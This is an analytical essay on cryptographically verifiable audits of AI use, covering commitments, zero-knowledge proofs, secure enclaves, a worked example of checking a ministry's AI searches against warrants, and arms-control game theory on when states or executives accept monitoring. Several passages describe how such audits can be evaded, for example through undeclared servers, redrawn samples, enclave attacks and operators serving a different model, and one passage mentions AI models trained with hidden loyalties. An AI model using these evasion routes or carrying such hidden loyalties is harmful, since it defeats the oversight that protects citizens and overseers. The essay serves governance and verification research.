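# Whether powerful actors would submit to cryptographically verifiable AI auditing

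## What a verifiable audit of AI use is and what it asks of the audited party

A verifiable audit of AI use checks what an organisation's AI systems did and who directed them, and outsiders can confirm the result through mathematics or secure hardware instead of trusting the organisation's word. The problem comes from arms control, where a government wants to show a rival that it is keeping an agreement without revealing its military secrets. Most of the tools come from cryptography, as mathematicians have known since the 1980s how to prove a statement about hidden data without revealing the data.

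The government or company whose AI use comes under examination is the audited party. The checking party is the regulator, rival state, court or public body that wants the assurance. Between them stands the verifier, meaning the hardware, code and procedure that carry out the check. (Much of the technical literature gives the name "verifier" to the checking party, which is worth knowing before opening any of it.)

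### Why check the people who give the orders

Most AI safety work examines the model, for example whether it could help someone build a weapon or whether it deceives its users. A model can pass every such test and still do great harm by reliably obeying a harmful order. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone who wanted to seize a state used to need soldiers, police officers and clerks, and the attempt could fail if enough of them refused, stalled or talked to a journalist. AI systems that do the same work remove this obstacle. Inspecting the model might reveal some of the dangers the paper describes, such as a hidden loyalty that a developer has trained into it. But when a president orders an obedient system to draw up lists of opponents, the model is not defective, and only a record of orders will show the misuse.

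Training models to refuse unlawful orders would help, but whoever controls a model can usually retrain it, and a model that processes one request at a time often lacks the context to distinguish a lawful order from an unlawful one. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a study of how states could check each other's AI, gives the example of hacking, where a model without detailed knowledge of the context may be unable to distinguish a defender's request from an attacker's. A more serious worry is that audits detect abuse only after it has happened, and someone who has already captured the state can dismiss the auditors. Audits of use are therefore probably better suited to abuse that builds up over months than to a seizure of power that takes days.

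### Three different things that people call an audit

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype for auditing what a model can do. An auditor loads test questions and a company loads its model into a sealed part of a computer, which then publishes a signed score. Neither side sees the other's material.

An audit of training examines how the developer made the model, such as which data and how much computing power it used. In the usual proposal, which Ansari (2026) describes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the developer saves snapshots of the model at intervals and records the order of the training data. An inspector then re-runs a few stretches of the training to check whether they lead from one snapshot to the next.

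An audit of use covers what happened once the system was deployed: which instructions it received, from whom, which data it opened and what it produced. A good result in an audit of abilities or training does not show that the system was used properly. Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, recall the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, when it emerged that the company's software behaved differently under test than on the road. An AI operator need not rig the test, because the same model that passed it can be used both to summarise tax law and to read a journalist's messages.

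In what follows, "audit" on its own means an audit of use, and a check on abilities is a test.

### Commitments, proofs, enclaves and attestation

A commitment is a short cryptographic fingerprint of a file, made with a hash function that turns a file of any length into a string of typically 64 characters. Changing even one comma in the file changes the whole string, and nobody can feasibly work back from the string to the file or find a second file with the same string. If a record is short enough to guess, the software adds a random number before hashing it. The audited party can hand over the string on Monday and produce the file in June, and anyone can then recompute the string to check that the file hasn't changed. Software can also combine a million fingerprints into one, and later reveal a single record with about twenty other fingerprints as evidence that it belongs to the set. A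 commitment doesn't show whether the record was true when the audited party committed to it.

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. The software rewrites a computation as a long series of additions and multiplications, which Scaramuzza and colleagues write as C(x, w) = y. The input x and the result y are public, and w is secret. The proof convinces the checking party that the audited party has a w that satisfies the equation, without revealing w. If x contains the commitment to a log of AI use and w is the log, y could be "no entry breaks rule 7".

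A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a part of a chip designed to run code on data without letting the machine's owner read that data. This practice is known as confidential computing. In a process called attestation, the chip uses a secret key installed at the factory to sign a statement of which code it ran, so the checking party can compare that code with the version both sides approved. Enclaves serve a similar purpose to zero-knowledge proofs and need far less computation, but they only work if the chip's maker is honest and the owner cannot break the chip open.

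### How the commitment scheme works

Harack and colleagues combine these tools into a scheme for states that distrust each other.

1. Both sides inspect two data centres. One belongs to the audited party; the other stands on neutral ground under joint oversight. Inspectors confirm which machines each building contains and how they connect, and leave seals, cameras and other sensors behind so that later tampering shows.
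2. Both sides close a digital perimeter around each building, so that no data should cross the boundary unnoticed.
3. The audited party does its ordinary work. As it does so, the hardware produces commitments to the inputs, outputs and code. Either enclaves on the AI chips make them, or special network equipment makes them from the traffic between machines. The audited party keeps the readable records, and the checking party gets only the fingerprints.
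4. Later the audited party sends the readable records, encrypted, to the neutral data centre. Machines there recompute the fingerprints and compare them with the ones the checking party already has. An altered record no longer matches.
5. Test code runs on the records inside enclaves. Both sides can review the code beforehand, though the checking party may keep some of the test content secret so that nobody can prepare for it. Only the result leaves the building, and the machines delete the records.

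This kind of audit is attractive because it tests the real records rather than a proxy such as electricity use, while the audited party keeps control of its own hardware and data. If the code returns an ambiguous answer, the two sides could let human assessors examine selected records and report only a yes or no for each judgment. But the assessors would remember what they saw, so Harack and colleagues consider restrictions on them ranging from a ban on certain jobs to years of living in isolation, which they concede looks unworkable in most cases.

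In a domestic version of the scheme, a regulator could build the "neutral" centre and invite industry and civil society to help verify it.

### A worked example: the ministry and the warrants

Suppose an interior ministry runs an AI system that searches citizens' messages for its investigators, and the law requires a court warrant for each search. The ministry declares which model, machines and store of messages the system uses, and wants to prove that it made no warrantless searches last quarter. An inspectorate that answers to parliament checks this claim.

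For every search, the system logs the time, the officer who gave the instruction, its full wording, the model version, the accounts opened, the output and the warrant number. It numbers the entries in sequence so that a missing one would show. Each hour, the hardware computes a cryptographic fingerprint of the new entries and sends it to the inspectorate. The courts do the same with their register of warrants, which stops anyone from adding a warrant afterwards to justify a search.

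At the end of the quarter, the two sides draw 300 entry numbers at random. The ministry delivers those entries to the jointly overseen data centre, where the code confirms that they match the fingerprints. It then checks that a warrant existed before the search began, that the system opened only accounts the warrant covers, and that the instruction contained no other request. The code outputs one line, "300 entries checked, all fingerprints valid, no violations", so the inspectorate learns no names and reads no messages.

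How much is that line worth? If a share p of the entries are violations, the chance that a random sample of n entries contains none of them is (1 − p)^n. With violations at 1% and a sample of 300, that is 0.99^300, or about 0.05. So the sample has a 95% chance of catching at least one violation:

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

Spot checks take little effort because the size of the log hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) uses the same formula to catch AI companies that secretly serve customers a cheaper model than the one they advertise.

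The figure still deserves some suspicion, because 1% of a log of a million searches is ten thousand illegal ones. If 0.1% were illegal, which is still a thousand searches, the same sample would have only a 26% chance of catching the ministry, and a 95% chance would take about 3,000 entries. If the ministry made just five illegal searches, all aimed at opposition leaders, 300 entries would have about a 0.15% chance of including one, and those five may well be the searches that matter most. Sampling can therefore detect widespread abuse, but the code has to check every entry to detect targeted abuse. This is quite feasible inside the data centre when the test is a simple look-up in the warrant register.

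Who draws the sample also matters. If the ministry's software picked the entries, officials could redo the draw until a clean sample came up, which at a 1% violation rate takes about twenty attempts on average. Song accounts for cheats who retry an astronomical number of times, and needs 315 samples per proof at the default settings. An outside source of randomness reduces this to 153 samples, though that version also tolerates a somewhat higher chance of error.

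The calculation assumes that the log is complete. A search run on a second server, outside the declared deployment, leaves no entry in the log, so no amount of sampling will find it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates the task of showing that declared uses follow the rules from that of showing that no undeclared uses exist. For the second task, it suggests devices on the network cables, power meters whose readings must add up to the declared work, whistleblower programmes and ordinary intelligence gathering. But these methods are aimed at operations that use thousands of chips for months, and a search tool for a few hundred targets could run on a handful. For the ministry, a better safeguard is probably to keep a separate log at the message store and require every access there to match an entry in the AI system's log.

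The test for a "violation" must also be sound. Baker and colleagues warn that compliance with a technical rule does not show that the rule achieves its purpose. A ministry could comply even though courts issue warrants for whole cities, or one entry might cover a sweep of ten thousand accounts. Errors in the code also weaken the audit. If it recognises only half of all violations, the 95% chance of detection falls to 78%. If it wrongly flags one lawful search in a hundred, an innocent ministry has a 95% chance of at least one flag, and somebody then has to look at the flagged entry, which begins to erode the secrecy.

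### Where the techniques stand in 2026

Commitments are a mature technique and take little computation. But as the ministry example shows, they only fix what somebody recorded, whether or not the record is accurate. Scaramuzza and colleagues describe the same weakness in zero-knowledge proofs to auditors. A proof covers the committed model and data, but showing that the running service uses them requires something more, such as attestation.

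The time needed to produce proofs has fallen quickly. In 2025 Harack and colleagues called zero-knowledge proofs impractical at scale. The older zkLLM system needed more than six minutes to prove one run of a 7-billion-parameter model, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). Since then, in *Sable*, Solberg (2026) has proved the work of a much larger model in a quarter of that time and has also described FlashProve, a system from the AI company Anthropic. The times below come from different hardware and tasks, so they show the trend but do not rank the systems.

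| System | Model | Proving time | Hides the model? | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds for one run | Yes | *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 | About 22 seconds on an ordinary processor | Yes | Solberg |
| FlashProve (2026) | 400 billion parameters, 16 billion active at a time | About 111 tokens (word fragments) per second on one AI chip | Yes | Solberg |
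| Sable (2026) | 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens on one graphics chip | No | Solberg |

Generating a proof still takes far more computing time than the work it covers. Solberg reports 41 to 50 times the computing time of the original run, and Song reports that FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long as a normal server processing the same input. Nobody would prove every query with that much overhead, but an audit could prove a sample. Solberg's system could prove 300 records of 4,096 tokens each in under eight hours for about 19 dollars, at the published rate of 6.4 cents per record. Money is therefore no longer the main obstacle to a sampled audit.

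Solberg's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights (the numbers that define it). Both Sable and FlashProve prove the work of a simplified copy that uses only whole numbers. Solberg's copy picks the same next token as the original 86% of the time, so the ministry would have to use the copy itself, or the proofs would describe a model nobody used. Song checks samples of the original computation instead, but at the default settings a provider could get just under half of it wrong and still pass. All of these systems prove only that a given model turned a given input into a given output. Checking whether a warrant existed is a separate and much smaller computation, closer to the simple credit-risk models for which Scaramuzza and colleagues produced proofs in under a second.

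Proofs about training lag behind. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that proving a single 512-token spot check takes 16 to 131 seconds for models of 0.125 to 13 billion parameters, and a full training run processes vastly more tokens. Ansari judges that the whole approach still needs research.

Enclaves are closest to everyday use. In the prototype by Schnabl and colleagues, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 inside an enclave, $2.61 on an ordinary processor without one and $0.12 on a graphics chip; they expect that enclaves on graphics chips could cut the overhead to about five times. Nvidia advertises large clusters of its Blackwell chips that run confidentially at close to normal speed. Security is in doubt, however, because researchers have repeatedly broken earlier enclaves and Nvidia did not design the version on its Hopper chips to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. Such attacks are a particular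 concern in an audit because the audited party owns the building that houses the chips. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) reasonably concludes that today's enclaves are probably good enough for commercial models, on which developers have already piloted them, but not for state secrets that the United States or China would try hard to steal.

Harack and colleagues know of no existing system that achieves the full scheme, but they think a few years of serious effort could produce a working approximation for data centres. It would cover only rules that programmers can express as operations on digital records. On its own, it could not cover AI systems that use outside tools such as the internet, which limits its usefulness because so much AI work now consists of using tools.

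### What the audited party gives up

The most obvious risk for the audited party is that the audit will expose its secrets. Even a perfect verifier releases a result, and a simple count of searches can reveal the pace of an investigation. Real verifiers leak more. Harack and colleagues note that someone who samples a chip's power draw a thousand times a second can extract data from it even under confidential computing, so the checking party may be able to use a sensor installed for verification to spy as well. They propose coarse, aggregated readings, which lower the risk but are also less informative.

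The audited party also loses the freedom to act unseen, even if nothing leaks. Every officer who wants a search has to give an instruction that is logged under a name. Emergencies have to fit a rule coded months earlier. This would affect an honest ministry too, because much lawful government work is improvised or embarrassing, and officials may hold back from things they are entitled to do.

A verifiable audit also makes misconduct harder to deny. When a leaked document shows a warrantless search today, the ministry can call it a forgery, blame a contractor or say the files have gone missing. Once the inspectorate holds the fingerprints, the ministry must either produce a record that matches them or visibly fail to. It can still refuse to open the log, because it keeps the readable copy, but everyone will know that the log exists and that the ministry will not show it. A successor who inherits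 the files can open them years later and use the fingerprints to prove that the new government did not make them up.

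## Working out whether a party gains by accepting

An audited party will accept losses like these only if refusing would leave it worse off. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) models this choice mathematically for states that might arm. The world spent about 2.2% of its output on its militaries in 2016, and rivals could save much of that money by agreeing to arm less, yet they seldom do. A state that wants to prove its honesty can let the other side look, so fear of cheating can't fully explain this. Coe and Vaynman argue that an inspector who looks for forbidden weapons also sees things that would help in a war.

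The model carries over to AI if "arming" means using AI in a way that the agreement forbids.

### The game

Two states, A and B, divide something such as territory or influence, worth 1 in each period. A is the checking party, and B is the audited party, which could arm. Both value later payoffs less, so each period of delay multiplies a payoff by δ, a number below 1. The whole stream is therefore worth 1/(1 − δ) today. Each period has four steps.

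1. A either offers B a share or takes a costly action that ends the game. The action could be an invasion, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. Coe and Vaynman treat these alike, because all of them are costly and all protect A's position.
2. B opens itself to monitoring or stays closed, and then accepts or rejects the offer. A rejection also leads to conflict.
3. If B accepts, it decides in secret whether to invest in arms. Investing costs k and succeeds with probability λ. B reveals a success at once, because it wants to bargain from its new strength.
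4. If the attempt fails, A may still find out about it. The chance is τ, which is higher when B is open than when it is closed. A never receives a false alarm.

How well each side does in a conflict depends on what happened before it. The illustration below uses the numbers in the table, which are invented.

| When conflict starts | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| B is closed and not newly armed | A_c = 4.5 | B_c = 3 |
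| B is open and not newly armed | A_o = 4.5 + sτ | B_o = 3 − sτ |
| B is newly armed | below 2 | B_n = 8 |

The difficulty lies in the middle row, where monitoring that detects cheating with probability τ also moves sτ of conflict value from B to A, because A learns where to strike or what to copy. Here s measures how much militarily useful information the monitoring leaks along with the answer about cheating.

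### The transparency and security requirements

Under a deal, B refrains from arming and A makes more generous offers in return. If A catches B cheating, the deal ends.

Some deals need no cooperation from B because A can see enough from outside. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections, since a battleship under construction was hard to hide from spies. By Coe and Vaynman's Corollary 1, such a closed deal exists if and only if unaided detection is good enough relative to the temptation to cheat.

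When it isn't, B has to open up, and Proposition 3 gives two conditions for a deal. Write N_A and N_B for what each side gets with no deal. If A catches B cheating while B is open, A can attack with what it has learned or go back to life without a deal. It picks whichever is worth more to it. P_A and P_B are the resulting values, and S = 1/(1 − δ) − P_A − P_B is the surplus that the deal saves. The transparency requirement is

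δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(B_n − P_B) − k

The left side is what B risks by cheating. It is the most A could pay B for good behaviour, multiplied by the chance that cheating ends the payments, either because the attempt succeeds and becomes public or because it fails and A detects it. The right side is B's temptation to cheat, which is the chance of becoming newly armed times the gain from it, minus the cost of trying. A higher τ makes the condition easier to meet, so the condition sets a minimum level of monitoring.

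The security requirement is

1 + δA_o − k + δ[λB_n + (1 − λ)N_B] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

Here B worries that A will sign, inspect B, and then use what it learned to attack or race ahead. B can instead refuse inspection and start arming. The deal has to give A at least as much as attacking an open B would, and give B at least as much as refusing inspection would. The condition is met when the total is large enough to cover both. A_o, A's payoff from attacking an open B, rises with the level of monitoring τ, so the condition limits how much monitoring the deal can include.

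If monitoring leaks nothing useful, the two sides will always make a deal, and detection never has to be perfect (Corollary 2). If there is a leak and unaided detection is too weak, an open deal exists if and only if the floor is no higher than the ceiling (Corollary 3).

In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman extend the game to two states that can both arm and both inspect. A severe leak on either side is enough to prevent a deal in this version, so one side's leak does not offset the other's.

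Coe and Vaynman test the theory against Iraq after 1991, the interwar conferences and the Cold War, and find officials worrying about this trade-off in all three. Inspections can reveal a weakness as easily as a strength. Britain resisted them partly because they would have shown how small its stocks of war material were. The three arms races account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but they are only three cases, and Coe and Vaynman chose them.

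### A worked illustration

Let δ = 0.9, λ = 0.3 and k = 0.1, with the conflict values in the table. Suppose A cannot detect anything without B's help. The total to divide is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Conflict leaves 4.5 + 3 = 7.5, so it destroys 2.5.

Without a deal, if A tolerated B's arming, B could keep investing until it succeeded. This would be worth (0.9 × 0.3 × 8 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.9 × 0.7) ≈ 5.57 to B, even if A offered it nothing in the meantime. B's attempts would cost about 0.27 on average, which leaves 10 − 0.27 − 5.57 ≈ 4.16 for A. A gets 4.5 from conflict, so it chooses conflict, and the no-deal values are N_A = 4.5 and N_B = 3.

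A closed deal (τ = 0) fails because B's temptation to cheat exceeds what it risks by cheating. The temptation is 0.9 × 0.3 × 5 − 0.1 = 1.25, and the risk is 0.9 × 0.3 × 2.5 = 0.675.

Now B opens up. The leak moves value from one side to the other without destroying any, so S stays at 2.5, and the transparency requirement becomes

0.675 + 1.575τ ≥ 1.25 + 0.27sτ, or τ ≥ 0.575/(1.575 − 0.27s)

The security requirement becomes

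9 + 0.9sτ ≤ 10, or sτ ≤ 1.11

| Leak s | Lowest τ that deters B | Highest τ that is safe for B | Is there a deal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.37 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.44 | 1 | Yes |
| 1.5 | 0.49 | 0.74 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.56 | Only at this one value |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.37 | No |

With s = 3, full openness would make B lose everything it could expect from a conflict. A needs at least a 75% chance of detection and B can't safely allow more than 37%, so they stay rivals even though a deal would save them 2.5. With s = 1, nearly any serious inspection is enough for a deal, and the limit for a deal is s = 2.

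A verifiable audit is an attempt to move up this table from s = 3 towards s = 0. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which applies Coe and Vaynman's argument to a race for superintelligence, defines the ideal as a process that reveals only whether a state complies. Diplomats have achieved some of this without cryptography. For example, the negotiators of the 1987 missile treaty redesigned inspections to show less. Coe and Vaynman suggest a trusted third party that looks at everything and reports only the verdict, but add that each side may suspect it of bias or of harbouring spies. A verifier whose code both sides have reviewed is roughly an attempt to build that third party in hardware.

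The table can also be used to judge roughly how good an audit is. The interior ministry's sample of 300 entries had a 26% chance of catching violations if they made up 0.1% of entries. With the numbers used here, that would not deter B even if the audit leaked nothing, because the floor at s = 0 is 37%. Undeclared machines also lower the effective τ. If only a third of the possible cheating would pass through the audited system, a test that catches 95% of the cheating in that system has an effective τ of about 0.32.

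Making refusal worse for B can also make a deal possible when s = 3. Suppose conflict is worth 2 to B instead of 3, perhaps because A has found allies who will join its sanctions. Then a deal exists for any τ between about 0.41 and 0.60, and the limit on s rises from 2 to about 3.75. A negotiator who can't reduce the leak should therefore consider what the other side faces if it refuses.

### Does a leak-free audit always win agreement?

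Corollary 2 is the hopeful part of the theory for people who build these tools. Coe and Vaynman even claim that the temptation to cheat doesn't matter if there is no leak. They argue that if monitoring is perfect, a cheat ends up where it would have been with no deal, because A sees the arming at once and responds as it would have anyway.

The illustration does not fully support this. With a perfect audit (s = 0 and τ = 1), the transparency requirement becomes 2.25 ≥ 4.5λ − 0.1, which fails once λ exceeds about 0.52. Without a deal, A acts before B has invested anything, but under a deal A waits, which gives B one attempt before A can react. If that attempt is likely enough to succeed, no feasible reward will stop B from making it.

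Coe and Vaynman avoid the problem by assuming that each period is short, so that k and λ are small. This is reasonable for battleships, which take years to build, but for AI it is the assumption that most needs checking. In practice λ is the chance that cheating pays off before the checking party can respond, so it depends on how often somebody reads the results and how quickly they can act. Hourly fingerprints don't lower λ if nobody tests them until the end of the year. If a forbidden project has a 15% chance of success each month, the chance grows to 39% over three months and 62% over six, which is past the limit if the other numbers stay the same.

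*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how long a follower would take to catch up with the leader by secretly breaking a pause in frontier AI development. In the model, a follower six months behind would need 12 months if it broke the pause at the start. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later goes faster. One started 12 months into the pause would take 8.6 months to catch up, and one started after 24 months would take 5.7.

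Gan also derives a floor and a ceiling on monitoring, but this ceiling is set by cost. Monitoring must produce findings fast enough to deter a breakout without costing either country more than the agreement is worth to it. At the start, deterrence requires about 0.032 findings a month, and the countries will pay for up to 0.056. After 18.9 months the floor rises above the ceiling, and a deal that both countries willingly signed is no longer worth its cost, although neither has cheated or changed its aims. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out the deal from the start.

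Gan chose the payoffs in the example, and no evidence determines their values, so the dates mean little, though the direction of the result is more trustworthy. Gan leaves out the harm transparency can do to a party's security, while Coe and Vaynman leave out the cost of monitoring because it is usually tiny next to the cost of arming. A real agreement has to keep both low enough for the parties to accept. Cryptographic proofs are now cheap enough that ignoring monitoring costs looks fair for the proofs themselves, but less so for jointly guarded data centres.

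In both models, detection can be far from certain. The minimum in Gan's model corresponds to a 32% chance of catching a breakout in time. A deal at that level deters a government that calculates as the model assumes, but a government that attempts a breakout anyway would succeed about two times in three.

### Protecting secrets and removing the motive to cheat

Cryptography lowers s. It does nothing to the size of the prize, and many people expect the prize in AI to be very large.

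Suppose success would give B a lasting monopoly, raising B_n from 8 to 9.5 out of 10. The limit on s then falls from 2 to about 0.9. At s = 1, where nearly any inspection worked before, A now needs a τ of at least 0.75 but B can't safely allow more than 0.66, so no deal is possible. A leak-free audit would still work if it caught at least 62% of attempts. A bigger prize therefore makes better cryptography more valuable, up to the point where speed makes it ineffective.

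A worse problem arises when the leader expects to win an open race. Coe and Vaynman assume that both sides know and agree on all the numbers. If B privately believes that a race is worth 6 to it, while A still expects 4.5, the two sides together want 10.5 out of 10, and no division will satisfy them both. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, reaches the same conclusion without numbers, finding that a deal in which the United States and China declare and monitor their large training runs is plausible only if neither expects a small lead to become a durable monopoly. The declarations would give a country that is behind a warning it might welcome, but a leader that expects a monopoly would lose part of its advantage by giving that warning.

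*The Manhattan Trap* is more optimistic about controlling the development of superintelligence than of AI in general, and holds that control could succeed even if the trade-off is less than ideal. The model supports this if B believes that an uncontrolled race would probably ruin B too, because the limit on s rises as the value of refusing falls. Much then depends on what leaders believe about the race, which a better proof system won't change.

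Coe and Vaynman's game does not include an audited party that is already secretly breaking the rule. In its no-deal outcome, A assumes that B is arming, so B has nothing to conceal and stays closed only to avoid giving A an advantage in a conflict. An interior ministry that secretly searches its opponents' messages has a different reason to refuse. The audit's answer would itself expose the violation, and no zero-knowledge proof can hide that answer from the checking party.

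Negotiators therefore need to protect secrets unrelated to compliance, which better engineering helps with. Separately, they need to remove the motive to cheat by changing the remaining terms of the transparency requirement. Defences can lower λ by making the forbidden use less likely to succeed. Requiring several officials to approve each sensitive use raises k, because it makes a secret violation harder to arrange. Rewards for compliance are more effective if the deal creates a larger surplus to fund them. For a party with past violations, it may also help to audit only from an agreed date onwards, though this leaves the earlier abuse unexamined.

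The model also assumes that the parties are already bargaining. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that the great powers had not reached that stage on nuclear weapons because their leaders didn't see the lack of an agreement as dangerous enough. Leaders also fear that if they look eager, the other side will demand concessions on something else. A state might therefore turn down a leak-free audit that it would welcome, only because it hopes to get something in return for accepting.

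### Where AI computing falls on the two scales

In their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe examine why s is high for some technologies and low for others. They place technologies on two scales, distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a military use from a civilian one. Integration is how widely the technology is used across the armed forces and the economy.

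Each scale affects a different requirement. When military and civilian uses look alike, an inspector has to look harder to reach a given τ. When a technology is widely integrated, the same inspection reveals more unrelated information, so s rises. Warships are in wide use but easy to recognise, so spies can do most of the monitoring. Nuclear technology is harder to distinguish, because a plant that enriches fuel can also enrich material for a bomb, so inspectors have to go inside. But nuclear sites stand apart from the rest of the military, and inspectors learn little there about tanks or aircraft. Technologies that are both hard to distinguish and widely integrated, such as cyber capabilities, fall into what Vaynman and Volpe call the dead zone for arms control.

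They also put AI in the dead zone. An algorithm that plans deliveries can also plan an attack, and AI is entering nearly every weapon and industry. They conclude that the harm to security from inspecting AI inevitably outweighs the benefits of restraint, and that an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency would not work.

"Inevitably" is too strong, because the conclusion assumes, as Vaynman and Volpe expect, that effective verification requires disclosing algorithms, training data and plans for using them. Verifiable audits are meant to remove that requirement. If code in a sealed data centre can check the records and release only one line, the checking party may learn little even when AI is highly integrated, though how little is uncertain. Daley points out that even a series of bare compliance results can reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments. Daley adds that the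 audited party must consider what a rival could infer from stored results with future AI, in a cycle where better monitoring also means better spying.

Distinguishing between uses is a harder problem for cryptography. Code can check a rule like "no search without a warrant" but not one like "no military planning", because a request to schedule trucks looks the same whether they carry food or shells.

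AI hardware does better on these scales than AI software. Daley writes that computing clusters for frontier AI sit "uneasily between the cases" of missile silos, which are easy to see, and biotechnology, where the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a weapon. A cluster with thousands of advanced chips fills a large building and draws a lot of power, so outsiders can find it. But they can't tell from outside whether it is serving customers or analysing intercepted messages, and it may do both on the same day. Clusters are therefore fairly easy to identify, which helps the search for undeclared machines, but their uses are very hard to tell apart, which makes audits of use difficult.

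A technology's position on the scales can also change. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in similar ways. By the 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos and the space rockets remained above ground, which made them easy to tell apart. The two governments did this for military and engineering reasons. Vaynman and Volpe think states could deliberately create a similar distinction for AI, for instance by running military systems on separate networks with distinct hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends building AI data centres away from other data centres and from sensitive military sites. In the model's terms, separation lowers s before any cryptography is developed, and it is probably cheapest to do during construction.

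The American defence think tank NIPP (2026) would reject this exercise. It considers it a category error to apply the "count-and-cap" methods of arms control to AI, which it sees as a general-purpose capability where nations compete over chips, factories and talent. It also argues that limits would favour China, which gains by slowing others down while it catches up. The first objection is stronger against a cap on AI itself than against an audit of a narrow rule about use, which sets no cap and doesn't restrict industrial competition. The second depends on how each country would fare without a deal, which no verification method can settle.

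### When the checking party is a legislature, a court or the public

The model needs some changes to fit a government and its own citizens. A is a legislature, a court or the electorate, and B is the executive. "Arming" means B using AI to put itself beyond challenge, for example by spying on the opposition. "Conflict" is whatever A can do to B for refusing the audit, and λ is the chance that the abuse secures B's position before anyone can respond.

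If the checking party has no credible answer to a refusal, an executive can refuse at no cost and has little reason to accept an audit, however good the cryptography is. In the illustration, A chose conflict because it was worth 4.5 and tolerance only 4.16. Conflict might be worth only 4 if the legislature's majority belonged to the president's party or feared blame for a fight over the budget. A would then prefer to tolerate the abuse, so B would get 5.57 by refusing, and the surplus from a deal would shrink from 2.5 to 0.27. Even with a perfect, leak-free audit, B would risk only 0.24 by cheating, which is less than the temptation of 0.56, so no deal would exist.

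A legislature acting as the checking party can withhold money or let legal powers expire. Cutting a whole ministry's budget is a poor threat, because voters who lose police protection will blame the legislature as well. Gan derives a similar condition for states, that a threat to respond is credible only if what the response recovers is worth more than its extra cost and risk. A narrow penalty meets this condition more easily. For example, the law could let the ministry's authority to use one search system lapse every quarter unless the verifier returns a valid result. A majority reluctant to penalize the ministry would then have to vote to excuse it, whereas under ordinary oversight it can excuse the ministry by doing nothing.

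A court can refuse warrants or exclude evidence without the executive's help. This gives it strong leverage over investigators who want convictions, but little over officials who want material for blackmail, because they never planned to go to court. A court order to switch the system off works only if the executive obeys, which may be in doubt.

The public can withhold votes and, in extreme cases, its cooperation. Elections are rare and cover every issue at once, so a missing audit result will decide few of them unless a legislature, a court or the press has already made it a scandal. An executive that could entrench itself between elections has a high λ with respect to voters. The public's threat probably works best through institutions that can act before the next election.

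The leak also means something different in a domestic audit. A ministry is harmed when a rival state learns its weaknesses, whether or not it complies with the rules, but a legislature may be entitled to know that the ministry wastes money or searches the wrong people. The essay *Make Powerful Machines Verifiable* goes further. It argues that governments and companies have no privacy rights, so they have no legitimate ground for refusing a check that keeps their real secrets hidden, and that refusing such a check amounts to a confession.

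This is attractive as a claim about legitimacy, but it gives the checking party no way to make the other party worse off for refusing. It also leaves out an honest reason to refuse, which is the risk of a false alarm. In Coe and Vaynman's model, A never gets a false alarm, and they expect that a modest rate of false alarms would change little, while a high rate would make deals harder to sustain. Even a small error rate will probably flag an innocent ministry eventually, and in domestic politics a single flag can end a minister's career.

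Political parties in a democracy have a reason to accept audits that rival states lack, because they alternate in power. A government that expects to lose the next election has reason to fear what its successor could do with the same AI systems, and an audit it accepts today will also bind that successor. This resembles the version of the game in which both sides can arm and inspect, except that the parties take turns. The incentive should be strongest when the next election looks close and the government has little to hide. It disappears if the government is confident of staying in power or intends to use the systems to stay there.

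## When rival states let inspectors in

Rival states don't share a country and its courts, as political parties that alternate in power do. Their longest experience of bargaining over intrusive checks comes from nuclear arms control. American governments proposed on-site inspections to the Soviet Union for more than thirty years, as Harahan recounts in *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, the official history of the American inspection agency, but few agreements included them until the late 1980s. When the Soviet government offered to open its missile sites, the American government began to reconsider opening its own.

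### Three inspections a year or seven

Between 1958 and 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried to agree on a ban on all nuclear tests. Distant instruments can detect a test in the atmosphere, but an underground test can look like a small earthquake on a seismograph. The United States therefore wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) traces the early US figure of 20 inspections a year to the idea of sampling a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory.

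Both sides then changed their positions. Most of the dates below come from Time's *world test ban chronology*, and the American figures for 1961 and 1962 come from Kennedy's *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963).

| Date | Inspections a year Washington wanted | Inspections a year Moscow offered |
|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | None |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
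| February 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
| April 1963 | About 4 (30 over seven years) | 2 or 3 |
| July 1963 | None, in a narrower treaty | None |

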